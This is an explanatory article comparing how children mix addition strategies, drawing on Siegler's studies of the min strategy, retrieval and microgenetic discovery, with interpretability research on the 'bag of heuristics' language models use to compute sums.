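# Children's mixed arithmetic strategies and the "bag of heuristics" in language models

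## How children add small numbers and how a language model outputs a sum

Children learning to add use several methods side by side. A five-year-old may count out one sum on her fingers, count up from the bigger number for the next, and answer a third from memory. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also add, and researchers who have looked inside some of them describe a mixture there too. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call it a "bag of heuristics", in which many small internal units, each making answers that fit some simple numerical pattern more likely, together produce the sum.

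A child's several methods and a model's many heuristics may be different kinds of mixture, even though their descriptions sound alike. A child could be picking one method for each problem, while a model could be adding up many partial contributions every time. Finding out requires knowing what happens between the question and the answer in each case.

### Five ways to add 8 and 5

Psychologists call a procedure for solving a problem a "strategy" if the person could have used a different one. Five strategies for adding small numbers come up often. The table shows 8+5 worked by each strategy. It also gives the number of counts for 5+8, because the order of the numbers matters for one strategy.

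| Strategy | Working for 8+5 | Counts for 8+5 | Counts for 5+8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting-all (also "sum" strategy) | 1 to 8, then 1 to 5, then 1 to 13 over everything | 26 | 26 |
| Counting-on from the first number | "8", then 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Min strategy (counting-on from the larger number) | "8", then 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Decomposition | 8+2=10, then 10+3=13 | none | none |
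| Retrieval | "13", straight from memory | none | none |

The figure of 26 comes from the routine that teachers show young children, which Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014) describe for 2+3 in *Two Plus Three Is Five*. The child says "one, two" while raising two fingers, says "one, two, three" while raising three more, and then counts all five raised fingers from one. That makes ten number words for a sum of five. The same routine for 8+5 takes 8+5+13 = 26 number words, though the child runs out of fingers before finishing.

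A child can also skip the two preliminary counts and go from one to thirteen in a single run, which Hansen and colleagues call the shortcut-sum strategy. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Is counting hindering learning?* (2020), a study of 166 third and fourth graders in Melbourne, uses "count-all" for this shorter run. The psychologist Robert Siegler also leaves out the preliminary counts in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, where he says the min strategy needs a tenth as many counts as counting-all on 9+1 and half as many on 5+5. With the full routine the fractions would be a twentieth and a quarter, so the min strategy saves far more on 9+1 either way.

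In the min strategy, the child starts at the larger number and counts up by the smaller, or minimum, number, which gives the strategy its name. On 8+5, this looks the same as counting on from the first number, because both start at eight. On 5+8, the min strategy still starts at eight, but counting on from the first number starts at five. The Melbourne researchers therefore did not put the larger number first in any of their 36 problems.

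Decomposition turns a problem into easier ones that the child already knows. It involves no counting but depends on memory, so a child who has to work out 8+2 on her fingers gains little from splitting 8+5 into 8+2+3. Retrieval means recalling the whole answer without working it out. A backup strategy is any method, usually counting, that a child uses when she does not try retrieval or does not trust the answer it gives.

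Researchers identify a child's strategy mostly by watching and asking. The Melbourne researchers asked "How did you do it?" after every answer and watched for moving fingers and bobbing heads. When the child's account differed from what they saw and the child was sure, they recorded the child's account. *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition strategy use* gave precedence to the experimenter's observation instead. That study also counted "I guessed" as retrieval if the experimenter had seen no other strategy. The evidence is therefore good for counting aloud but weaker for silent strategies, and some of what researchers record as retrieval may be something else.

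### Stages and overlapping waves

In the older view of development, children use a different method at each age. As Siegler describes it, first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, and children beyond third grade recall the answer. Siegler compares this view to a staircase in his book *Emerging Minds*, which Annie Murphy Paul quotes in Time's *Learning Doesn't Progress the Way You Think It Does*. A child thinks in one way for a long time (the tread), shifts suddenly (the riser), and then thinks in a higher way for another long time.

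Siegler's alternative is the overlapping-waves model, in which several strategies coexist and the share of each rises or falls gradually. The usual graph has age or experience on the horizontal axis and the percentage of problems on which children use each strategy on the vertical axis. The curve for counting-all starts high and falls. The curve for the min strategy starts near zero, rises and then falls, while the curve for retrieval rises later and ends highest. At any age, children use several strategies, and the percentages add up to 100%. On the same graph, the staircase model would show one strategy at 100% until the next replaced it.

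The curves need not move smoothly, either. *Learning in Waves*, Bower's Science News report on this research, describes Siegler's summary of about fifty close-up studies of learning. The summary includes "tactical retreats": children who have found a better method often go back to an older one for a while.

A graph of class averages could show smooth, overlapping waves even if every child moved through the strategies one at a time, provided that children reached each new strategy at different ages. Ruling this out requires evidence about individual children. Siegler reports that most of the children he questioned used at least three approaches to addition, even though their averaged solution times fitted the min strategy alone. In a review, *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities*, Vogel and De Smedt (2021) take it as established that all the arithmetic strategies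 remain available as children develop, while the frequency with which children use each one changes.

The question is less settled for intellectual development in general. *Beyond Structure and Change* compared overlapping and strict-stage models using two rounds of data on children. It found clearer support for overlap and shifting dominance than for successive, isolated stages, but could not establish a precise timetable.

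### From prompt to answer in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as a series of pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. Llama3-8B, a model from Meta that Nikankin and colleagues studied, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so "8 + 5 =" is four tokens and the answer is one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) confined its arithmetic experiments to a Llama model because two others, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

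At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer of the network adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MLP}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of that layer's two parts.

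Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Addition needs this because the model produces the answer at the position of the "=" sign, and the "=" token itself contains no information about the 8 or the 5. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), works on one position at a time, using the information attention has moved there. Nikankin and colleagues found that in Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers raise the score of the right answer.

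An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds more or less strongly to what it finds in the residual stream, and this activation multiplies a fixed list of numbers belonging to that neuron. The MLP's output is the sum of all these products:

$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_n a_n \mathbf{v}_n$$

with $a_n$ the activation of neuron $n$ and $\mathbf{v}_n$ its fixed list. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

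$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Every part of the network adds its output to the residual stream, so a logit is roughly a sum of contributions from those parts. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) rearranges the whole computation into such a sum, with each component contributing directly to the logits.

An example with invented numbers shows how neurons' combined effects on the logits can favor the correct answer to 8 + 5 even though no single neuron adds 8 and 5. Suppose the only possible answers are 12, 13 and 14, and their logits start out equal. One neuron adds 1 to the logits of 12 and 13, and another adds 1 to those of 13 and 14. The logit of 13 is then 1 higher than the other two, and softmax gives 13 a probability of 58%, against 21% for each of the others. A third neuron, which adds 1 to the logit of every odd number, raises the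 probability of 13 to 79%.

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to the logits, and it yields one token. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that a model writes long answers by predicting one token at a time. The program adds each new token to the text and runs the network again. If the model answers 8+5 immediately with a single token, it computes the answer entirely within one pass. If it first writes out intermediate steps, it has several passes, and each can draw on the text that earlier ones produced.

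### Switching parts off and swapping them

Nobody can ask a neuron how it did the sum. Researchers interfere with the network instead, and they do it in two main ways.

Ablation switches a component off, or fixes it at its average activity over many prompts, to see which abilities the model loses. Activation patching copies a component's activity from one prompt into another. To test an MLP layer, for instance, a researcher could record its activity on "2 + 4 =" and insert it while the model processes "8 + 5 =". If 6 becomes more likely and 13 less likely, the layer's activity affects the answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) instead treats patching as one type of ablation.

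Both methods help researchers find a circuit, the subset of components that produces the model's behaviour on a task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory patching from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, researchers change one component at a time to see which ones matter. In confirmatory patching, they change many at once to check that the proposed circuit includes every component needed for the task. Nikankin and colleagues did both, first patching single components and then setting every component outside their circuit to its average value.

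Redundancy makes the results harder to interpret. In the invented example, switching off the odd-number neuron lowers the probability of 13 from 79% to 58%, but 13 remains the most likely answer. A researcher who measured only accuracy would see no change and might conclude that the neuron did nothing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the measure and the value that replaces the component's activity among the choices that can change the outcome of such an experiment. It also cites a finding that patching can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that does not normally carry the relevant information.

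*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes patching, which tests whether a component is sufficient to change the answer, from ablation, which tests whether it is necessary. When several redundant components could each change the answer, patching any one of them may do so even though the model doesn't need that component. The two tests are therefore likely to disagree sometimes when a mechanism has many overlapping parts.

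### Five points of comparison

The comparison between children and models turns on five points.

1. One method or many at once. A child may use a single strategy on a given problem, or several may contribute to the same answer. The same question applies to a model's heuristics.
2. Steps in time. Counting "nine, ten, eleven" has an order, and each count takes time. A forward pass also has an order, since one layer follows another, but its layers need not correspond to steps in a calculation.
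3. Sensitivity to difficulty and confidence. Four- and five-year-olds usually retrieve the answer to an easy problem such as 2+2 and use a visible strategy such as counting from one on a harder one such as 4+3, according to a figure caption from the publisher Macmillan that draws on Siegler's data. Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, set out the usual explanation: a child states a recalled answer if her confidence in it reaches a threshold, the confidence criterion, and otherwise falls back on a backup strategy. A model's mixture might or might not shift in a comparable way when a sum is hard.
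4. Change with learning. In children the shares of the strategies rise and fall over months and years. For a model, the counterpart would be a change in the make-up of its heuristics during training.
5. Discovery of new methods. Children come up with faster ways of adding that nobody has taught them, a fact that *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development* sets out to explain. Training also gives a network abilities that no programmer wrote into it, and the question is whether it acquires them in anything like the way a child finds a new strategy.

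## Siegler's 1987 study: five addition methods hidden in one average

From the early 1970s until the late 1980s, psychologists widely accepted the min model, which holds that first and second graders add small numbers by the min strategy alone. Their evidence was that the model fitted children's answer times well. In 1987, Siegler found that it also fitted the answer times well for children who said they had used the min strategy on only about a third of the problems.

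### Predicting how long a sum should take

The model goes back to Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First-Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, who compared a child's adding to the working of a simple counter. The child sets the counter to some number, which takes a fixed time $a$, and then raises it one step at a time, each step taking a time $b$. An answer that needs $x$ steps therefore takes

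$$T = a + bx$$

The value of $x$ depends on the method. A child who starts at zero and adds both numbers needs as many steps as the total, while a child who starts at the larger number needs only as many as the smaller. Suppes and Groen also considered starting at the first number, the second, or the smaller, which gave them five models to compare.

Suppes and Groen tested the models on thirty first graders, who answered 21 problems with totals of five or less by pressing buttons marked 0 to 5. The children made too few mistakes to analyze, so they used the response times for correct answers. The min model fitted best, with $a$ at 3.26 seconds and $b$ at 0.71 seconds. For 3+2 it predicts 3.26 + 2 × 0.71 = 4.68 seconds. The problems in the table all have a total of five, so a child who counts up from zero should take equally long on each.

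| Problem | Predicted if children count from zero | Predicted by the min model | Children's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5+0 | 4.05 s | 3.26 s | 3.03 s |
| 4+1 | 4.05 s | 3.97 s | 4.53 s |
| 3+2 | 4.05 s | 4.68 s | just over 5 s |

The children's times rose with the smaller number, although their teachers do not seem to have taught them the min strategy. The test was limited because the smaller number never went above two. Suppes and Groen conceded that special rules for adding 0 or 1 might explain the times just as well.

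Groen and Parkman's 1972 study used bigger numbers and became the standard reference for the model. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) reports that it gave first graders problems up to 5+4. The smaller number again best predicted the children's times, with each count adding 0.41 seconds. At that rate, 5+4 should take 1.64 seconds longer than 5+0, and swapping the two numbers should make no difference. Ties such as 3+3 did not fit the model. Children answered them faster, and bigger ties seemed to take no longer than small ones. Groen and Parkman suggested that children recalled the answers to ties.

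Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but by only 0.02 seconds per count, which is faster than anyone can count. Groen and Parkman proposed that adults recall nearly every answer and fall back on counting in about 5% of trials. If adults then count at the children's speed of 0.41 seconds per count, the average increase would be 5% of that, or about 0.02 seconds. So Groen and Parkman explained the adults' line as an average of two methods, yet took the children's line (ties aside) as evidence of a single method.

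Suppes and Groen had already warned that children might use different methods on the same problem, in which case their equation would not hold for averaged times. They also pointed out that a child who looks up answers in a mental table could produce exactly the same times as a child who counts, if scanning the table took correspondingly longer on problems that take more counting. Later researchers nevertheless kept confirming the prediction. According to Siegler, it held in Europe and North America, in standard and special education, and for individual children as well as groups.

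### What the children said they had done

Like earlier researchers, Siegler timed kindergartners, first graders and second graders on simple additions. He also asked the children how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times rose linearly with the smaller number, as in the earlier studies. He writes that from those averages alone, he would have drawn the usual conclusion that first and second graders consistently use the min strategy.

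The children instead reported using five approaches between them, and most reported at least three. They said they had used the min strategy on only 36% of trials. Siegler names the min strategy, counting from one, and retrieval as the approaches that young children use most.

### How a mixture can make a straight line

An invented example shows how a mixture of methods can produce the line that a single method predicts, even when nobody uses that method.

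Suppose the children in a class use only two methods to answer four problems that each add up to ten. Recalling the answer always takes 2 seconds. Counting from one always takes 7 seconds, because the child counts to ten on every problem. The children recall the answer less often as the smaller number grows.

| Problem | Trials with recall (2 s) | Trials with counting from one (7 s) | Average time |
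|---|---|---|---|
| 9+1 | 90% | 10% | 2.5 s |
| 8+2 | 80% | 20% | 3.0 s |
| 7+3 | 70% | 30% | 3.5 s |
| 6+4 | 60% | 40% | 4.0 s |

Neither method takes longer when the smaller number is bigger, but the averages lie exactly on the line $T = 2 + 0.5 \times$ (smaller number). A researcher who had only the last column would wrongly conclude that the children count up from the larger number at half a second per count.

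In general, the average time on a problem $q$ is

$$\bar{T}(q) = \sum_s p_s(q)\, T_s(q)$$

where $p_s(q)$ is the share of trials on which children use method $s$ and $T_s(q)$ is the time that method takes. The average can rise because a method takes longer on some problems, or because children switch to slower methods on those problems. Only the shares change in the example.

Real children choose strategies in a similar way. Siegler reports that they retrieve answers most often when both numbers are small and count from one mainly when both are large, so slow answers are more common on problems whose smaller number is fairly large. But the children in his study used the min strategy on a third of trials, so some of the rise in his average times must have come from real counting-on.

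Averaging also hides how fast children count. Suppose they use the min strategy on 36% of the trials for each problem, taking one second per count, and their other trials take the same time regardless of the problem. The average time then rises by only 0.36 seconds for each extra count. A researcher who read that as the time per count would think the children counted almost three times as fast as they did.

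### Sorting the times by report

In the invented class, separating the trials by method before averaging solves the problem. The recall trials would then average 2 seconds on every problem and the counting trials 7 seconds, so the smaller number would not predict solution time in either group. Siegler did the same with his real data, grouping trials by the method each child reported.

On the trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times. That was a better fit than in Siegler's data as a whole, and better than in past studies. On the trials where they reported something else, the model never accounted for as much as 40%, and other predictors did better. Variance measures how widely the times spread around their average, and the share that a model accounts for is

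$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (T_i - \hat{T}_i)^2}{\sum_i (T_i - \bar{T})^2}$$

where $T_i$ is an observed time, $\hat{T}_i$ is the model's prediction for it and $\bar{T}$ is the overall average. A model that predicts every time exactly scores 100%.

These figures are good evidence that the children's reports were mostly right. If the children had made up their explanations at random, sorting the trials by report would have produced random groups, and the min model should have fitted each group about equally well. But the model fitted the trials where children reported using the min strategy better than it fitted the full set. Those were barely a third of the trials, and averages over fewer trials are noisier, which, if anything, might have made the fit slightly worse.

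The sorted times are also evidence about whether a child uses one method on a problem or blends several. If every answer mixed counting and recall in similar proportions, it would be hard to explain why the times for one group of trials followed the counting line so much more closely than the others. On trials where children reported using the min method, counting seems to have determined how long they took. They may still have tried to recall the answer first and given up, because a failed attempt of fixed length would slow all of those answers by the same amount without changing the slope of the line.

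### Can a six-year-old say how she added?

Psychologists had been wary of verbal reports for decades. Ericsson and Simon (1980) trace this wariness to the triumph of behaviorism, which accepted only observable behavior as data, over introspection. A child might invent an explanation to please the adult asking, and the questions might also change how she adds.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found both problems when they tested 24 students on four tasks. Thinking aloud lowered the students' accuracy by 14 percentage points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose between two gambles. On all four tasks, students who described their thinking after solving a problem forgot or made up a substantial part of it.

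Adding three three-digit numbers strains memory far more than adding 3+6, which is partly why Russo and colleagues included the task. The children in Siegler's study also explained their methods after answering, so talking could not interrupt the addition. But they would soon have learned to expect the question, and might have chosen methods that are easy to describe more often as a result.

Robinson (2001), in *The validity of verbal reports in children's subtraction*, tested for effects of this kind by comparing first, third and fifth graders who explained how they subtracted with others who solved the problems without explaining. Reporting had few effects on performance, and the reports were accurate. The children also found it easier to explain afterwards than while working. Jolles (2015), in *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, similarly found that the reports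 of 106 Dutch children largely agreed with known patterns of speed, accuracy and error. Neither study was about addition, but children who can report how they subtract can probably also report how they add.

Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check verbal reports against other data each time, even when theory predicts that the reports are accurate. Siegler's sorting of the solution times was one such check. The advice also applies to a language model's explanation of its own arithmetic, which researchers can compare with activity inside the network.

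Researchers can also check a child's account by watching her add. In a later study, Siegler videotaped children as they added, and some who audibly started at the larger number said they had counted from one. *Unpacking associations among children’s spatial skills, mathematics, and arithmetic strategies* recorded a child as having counted if she counted on her fingers and then said she just knew the answer.

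Researchers can also infer a child's method without asking. *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children's problem-solving* (Mistry, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical model that estimates a child's likely method on each trial from her speed and accuracy. The researchers applied it to second and third graders and compared the estimates with the children's own reports, collected separately. The two agreed closely across problems, with a correlation of 0.89. They agreed much less across children, with a rank correlation of 0.19, although the children's reports on different sets of problems correlated with each other at only 0.28. Reports therefore look more reliable for identifying which problems make children count than for measuring how much a particular child counts.

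A child who sits still and says "I just knew it" may have counted too quickly to notice. Barrouillet and Thevenot raise the same possibility for adults. They timed 91 adults on the sixteen additions of numbers from 1 to 4, which most psychologists assume adults answer from memory. Times rose steadily with the size of both numbers, and the adults took 676 milliseconds to answer 1+2 but 748 to answer 4+2. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggest that people move very fast along a mental number line or through the sequence of number words. Andras and Macizo (2025) disagree in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*. They tested 61 first and sixth graders and found that the times fit more easily with a shift from working answers out to recalling them.

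If Barrouillet and Thevenot are right, some of the trials that Siegler classified as retrieval were fast counting, and his list of methods would need revising. The min model would still not explain how his children added, because the times on those trials did not fit the line it predicts.

### The trouble with averages

Siegler called his 1987 paper *The perils of averaging data over strategies*. Teachers College, Columbia University's *Selected Publications from 1976 to 1995* lists his 1989 paper on children's subtraction as *Hazards of mental chronometry*. Mental chronometry is the use of response times to infer how people think.

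The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes studies of decision making that went wrong by ignoring differences between individuals. Analysing each child separately would not have solved the problem here. Siegler and Campbell note in *Diagnosing Individual Differences in Strategy Choice Procedures* that a child often uses one strategy on one occasion and a different one a few minutes later. One child's average is therefore also a mixture of strategies, which may be why the min model had seemed to fit individual children.

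Siegler could detect the mixture because the children reported how they had solved each problem, which let him sort the times by method before averaging them. Collecting more times without these reports would not have revealed it. In the invented class, a million more answers would only bring the averages closer to the same misleading line.

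## How young children discovered counting on from the larger number

Schools teach counting-all, but children seem to invent the min strategy themselves. Siegler's 1987 study could not show how they discover it, because many of the children already used it. So he and Eric Jenkins, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for younger children who did not yet use it and recorded them adding until most had discovered it. Their book, *How Children Discover New Strategies*, came out in 1989.

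### Up to 210 problems per child

Siegler and Jenkins tested four- and five-year-olds and chose those who could add by counting-all but showed no sign of knowing the min strategy. Siegler and Araya (2005), in Kail's *Advances in Child Development and Behavior*, report that each child then had about three sessions a week for eleven weeks, with seven problems per session. The researchers videotaped the children and asked after every answer how they had solved the problem. Each child solved between 140 and 210 problems.

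For the first seven weeks, neither number in a problem was larger than five. In week eight the researchers introduced "challenge problems" such as 2+23, and in the last three weeks they mixed easy problems, challenge problems and intermediate ones such as 9+3.

Psychologists call this a microgenetic study. Siegler and Crowley (1991), in *The microgenetic method*, define it by three features. Researchers observe individual children throughout the period of change, observe them often relative to how fast the change happens, and analyze every trial to infer what produced the change.

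Suppose a researcher tests a girl once a year and finds her counting everything at five and counting on from the larger number at six. Siegler and Araya argue that children rarely take a path as direct as these two results suggest. The researcher also cannot tell from yearly tests what problem the girl was solving when she first counted on, or whether she noticed doing anything new. A single short test can miss a strategy she already has. If she counts on for one problem in ten, chosen at random, the chance that she never does so in a session of seven problems is $0.9^7$, or 48%.

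Observing each child so much limited the study to a few children. In a conference report written while the study was still running, Siegler said that seven of nine children had discovered the strategy. Jones and VanLehn (1991), citing the finished book, give the figure as seven of eight in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*. Every percentage about the discoveries is therefore based on seven children. Hansen and colleagues could not reanalyze the results in detail because the raw data were unavailable.

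### Discoveries on easy problems

Some children first used the min strategy within five sessions, while others first used it between the 25th and 30th. The tapes show no help from the experimenter, and Siegler and Jenkins found no instruction at school beyond counting-all. "Discovery" here means the first use the researchers observed, so a child might have tried the strategy at home earlier.

Many theories of learning at the time held that people find new methods when they reach an impasse, a point where no method they know will work. Siegler and Jenkins looked for impasses and found none. According to Jones and VanLehn, the problems on which children first used the min strategy included 3+1, 4+1 and 5+2, and some children had already solved the same problem by an older method. The children took longer than usual on the discovery trial and on the problems just before it, but their error rates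 did not suggest that these problems were hard for them.

Siegler and Jenkins suggested that impasses may matter mainly when a child's old method gives wrong answers. A child whose method works but is slow may improve it for other reasons. In *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, Siegler (2003) lists several later studies in which children also found new strategies while their old ones still worked.

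The children moved from counting-all to the min strategy in steps. All eight took up the shortcut-sum strategy (a single count from one to the total), most of them shortly before they discovered the min strategy. Some then began to count the larger number first, still starting from one. The table shows these steps for 2+5.

| Method | Working for 2+5 | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting-all | 1 to 2, then 1 to 5, then 1 to 7 | 14 |
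| Shortcut-sum | 1 to 7, keeping track of five counts after "2" | 7 |
| Shortcut-sum, larger number first | 1 to 7, keeping track of two counts after "5" | 7 |
| Min strategy | "5", then 6, 7 | 2 |

The two middle methods sound identical, but a child who raises a finger for each count of the second number raises five fingers in one and two in the other.

Jones and VanLehn break the change from counting-all to the min strategy into three independent parts. The child counts the second number and the total at the same time, starts with the larger number, and names that number instead of counting up to it. The rows of the table add these changes one by one. A child may therefore have built a method from separate parts and still pick it as a whole when solving a problem.

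Only one child ever used another strategy that seems like a natural halfway step, counting on from the first number whether or not it was larger. That child used it on six trials, all after discovering the min strategy.

### Slow to catch on

Most of the children who discovered the min strategy in the first seven weeks hardly used it afterwards. Siegler and Araya report that it spread slowly even among children who said it meant less counting or praised themselves for a "smart answer".

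The problems gave the children little reason to adopt the min strategy quickly. On 3+1, the shortcut-sum strategy takes four counts and the min strategy takes one, so a child avoids only three easy counts. Young children also find it harder to count up from an arbitrary number than from one. Siegler notes that each count is slower and more error-prone, which offsets some of the benefit of counting less.

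Some children could explain the new strategy the first time they used it, while others did not notice it and said they had counted from one. Siegler and Jenkins divided the discoverers by how aware they seemed. Jones and VanLehn report that the more aware group went on to use the min strategy on about 60% of the trials on which they counted at all, and the less aware group on less than 10%.

The seven discoverers were split into two groups, so one unusual child could change either group's figure a lot. The aware children might also have been better at arithmetic to begin with. Crowley and Siegler, in *Explanation and Generalization in Young Children's Strategy Learning*, offer some evidence that understanding has a real effect. They found that explanations helped children keep using a new strategy when older strategies competed with it, whether the children came up with the explanation themselves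 or learned it from the experimenter.

That finding also raises a problem for the method, because Siegler and Jenkins asked for an explanation after every answer, and their questions may have sped up the change they wanted to measure. Bower mentions a broader doubt about whether microgenetic studies capture how children learn in real-world settings. The children in this study solved seven sums and explained each answer three times a week for eleven weeks, which few children do outside a study.

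### What the challenge problems changed

Within two sessions of the first challenge problems, the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted. It stayed common after the researchers went back to more ordinary problems such as 7+4.

Counting-all on 24+3 takes 54 counts, while the min strategy takes three. A child who knew both methods could use either on 3+1, but only the min strategy was practical on 24+3.

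Part of the jump in the min strategy's share of counting trials may come from children giving up. Children who had not discovered the strategy tended to give up on the challenge problems, and a trial on which a child gives up is not a counting trial. For example, if children use the min strategy on 15 of 100 counting trials, and then give up on 50 of the 85 where they would have counted another way, the strategy's share doubles to 30% although nobody uses it more. But giving up cannot explain why the share stayed high on ordinary problems, so the children who knew the strategy probably did use it much more often.

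It is less clear whether the challenge problems also led children to discover the strategy. In the conference report, Siegler thought they strongly promoted discovery, but he later wrote with Araya that they produced no discoveries among children who had not already made one. Jones and VanLehn likewise say that no child first used the min strategy on a challenge problem, but the list of first uses they quote from the book includes 1+24.

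*Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems* (Grupe and Bray, 1997) reports that 71% of the discoveries in the original study came on small problems and 14.5% each on larger problems and challenge problems. Among seven children, that must mean five, one and one. So one child probably did make the discovery on a challenge problem, and another on one of the intermediate problems that came after the challenge problems.

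The 71% is weak evidence that easy problems are better for discovery. The children saw only small problems for seven of the eleven weeks (64% of the time) and some small problems in the last three, so most of the discoveries would have happened on small problems even if size made no difference.

In a larger study of their own, Grupe and Bray gave 27 kindergartners in Birmingham, Alabama, all the problem types from the beginning. The children had two sessions a week for twelve weeks, each with six small problems, three larger ones and three challenge problems. They discovered the min strategy equally often on each type, so a discovery was twice as likely on any given larger or challenge problem as on a small one.

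Grupe and Bray think that the harder problems helped children find the min strategy. But the children answered at least 78% of discovery trials correctly, so they did not need to be stuck first. Thirteen of them also had forty small plastic bears to count with, but they mostly preferred their fingers, and having the bears made no difference to discovery.

### Why the children made no false starts

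According to Siegler and Araya, none of the children ever used a strategy that could not work in principle, such as solving 3+5 by counting the three twice and leaving out the five. This is surprising, because children who experiment with new ways of adding should try some bad ones. The children made mistakes on about 15% of problems, but Siegler and Jenkins judged that these did not come from misunderstanding what addition is.

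Siegler and Jenkins proposed that before children discover the min strategy, they already have a "goal sketch", an idea of what any legal strategy has to achieve. An addition strategy must represent the size of each number and combine the two into one answer. The min strategy meets these requirements for 3+5 because the starting point represents the five and the three counts represent the three. Counting the three twice fails because it leaves out the five.

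Siegler and Kevin Crowley tested the idea in 1994 by asking five-year-olds to judge how smart a puppet's three ways of adding were: counting-all, the min strategy, and a faulty procedure that counted the first number twice. Children who did not yet use the min strategy could evidently recognize that it was good, since they rated it much smarter than the faulty procedure and slightly smarter than counting-all, their usual method.

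In *The application and development of an addition goal sketch*, Baroody, Tiilikainen and Tai (2006) interviewed 20 kindergartners about correct and incorrect addition procedures. The results did not support the prediction that children with a goal sketch would recognize counting-on as correct before using it. Baroody and colleagues conclude that children need a leap in their understanding of addition before they can judge or learn such a method. If so, a goal sketch could not guide a child to the min strategy as Siegler and Jenkins suggested.

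Jones and VanLehn think that feedback, rather than knowledge of the principles of addition, could have kept the children from using bad strategies. The experimenter told the children whether each answer was right and gave them a gold star if it was. In Jones and VanLehn's computer simulation, which has no principles of addition built in, feedback is enough to prevent bad strategies. But the program learns whether individual steps will work, while the children learned only whether their final answer was right. A child who relied on that would have to try a faulty strategy at least once before rejecting it, and the researchers never saw a child try one.

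Hansen and colleagues ask how a preschooler could know enough to judge addition strategies before she has mastered addition. They suggest that she doesn't need this knowledge, because she explores mainly by falling back on counting routines she already knows well. A child who has just counted out the first number may keep going out of habit instead of starting again at one. This happens to be the start of the shortcut-sum strategy, and it gives the right answer if she stops in time. If this account is right, children should sometimes count too far. Siegler and Jenkins did occasionally see this, though a child who lost track of her fingers could make the same mistake.

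## From first grade to adulthood: how the mix of strategies changes

The children in Siegler and Jenkins's study mostly switched from one way of counting to another. Over the school years, the larger change is from counting to recalling answers from memory. Psychologists broadly agree on this shift but disagree about how adults do sums as small as 3+2. Most think adults recall the answer. A group at the University of Geneva thinks adults still count, so fast that they don't notice.

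### From counting to memory

Many children already recall a lot of answers in first grade. In *Individual Differences in Children's Early Strategy Behavior in Arithmetic Tasks* (2013), Lindberg, Linkersdörfer and colleagues gave 73 German first graders 18 sums in the range up to ten and 12 harder ones up to twenty. The researchers videotaped the children, asked them how they had solved each problem, and compared groups with low, middle and high scores on an arithmetic test.

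| Group | Sums | Retrieval | Decomposition | Counting | Guessing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | up to 10 | 39% | 6% | 22% | 33% |
| Low | up to 20 | 17% | 11% | 39% | 29% |
| Middle | up to 10 | 52% | 3% | 21% | 24% |
| Middle | up to 20 | 32% | 17% | 26% | 22% |
| High | up to 10 | 74% | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| High | up to 20 | 50% | 3% | 17% | 30% |

Every child, including the high achievers, used methods from at least two of these categories on the easy sums. The share in the last column is large, so the real share of any other method could be much higher.

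It is hard to say which method is most accurate. On the harder sums, low achievers got about a quarter of the answers wrong when they counted and none wrong when they recalled. (These rates are the errors Lindberg and colleagues report for each method, divided by how often the children used it.) But the children probably recalled answers only to sums they knew well, which would mean they counted on the sums they found more difficult.

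Lindberg and colleagues also quote figures from Imbo and Vandierendonck (2007) for single-digit addition in older children. Fourth graders recalled 46% of the answers and used more elaborate strategies, such as decomposition, for 41%. Fifth graders recalled 67% and sixth graders 60%, and both grades still used counting for 18% of the sums. The grades were made up of different children, so the drop from 67% to 60% does not mean that anyone went back to an older method. These figures are also not directly comparable with the German ones. The middle group of first graders recalled more answers on sums up to ten than the fourth graders did, presumably because the first graders' sums were easier.

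Testing the same children twice avoids this problem. In *Cognitive Addition*, researchers gave 26 first and second graders 40 simple sums and repeated the task ten months later. The second time, the children recalled more answers and counted less, and they were faster at both. Twelve children with mathematical disabilities took the same tests, and their mix of strategies did not reliably change.

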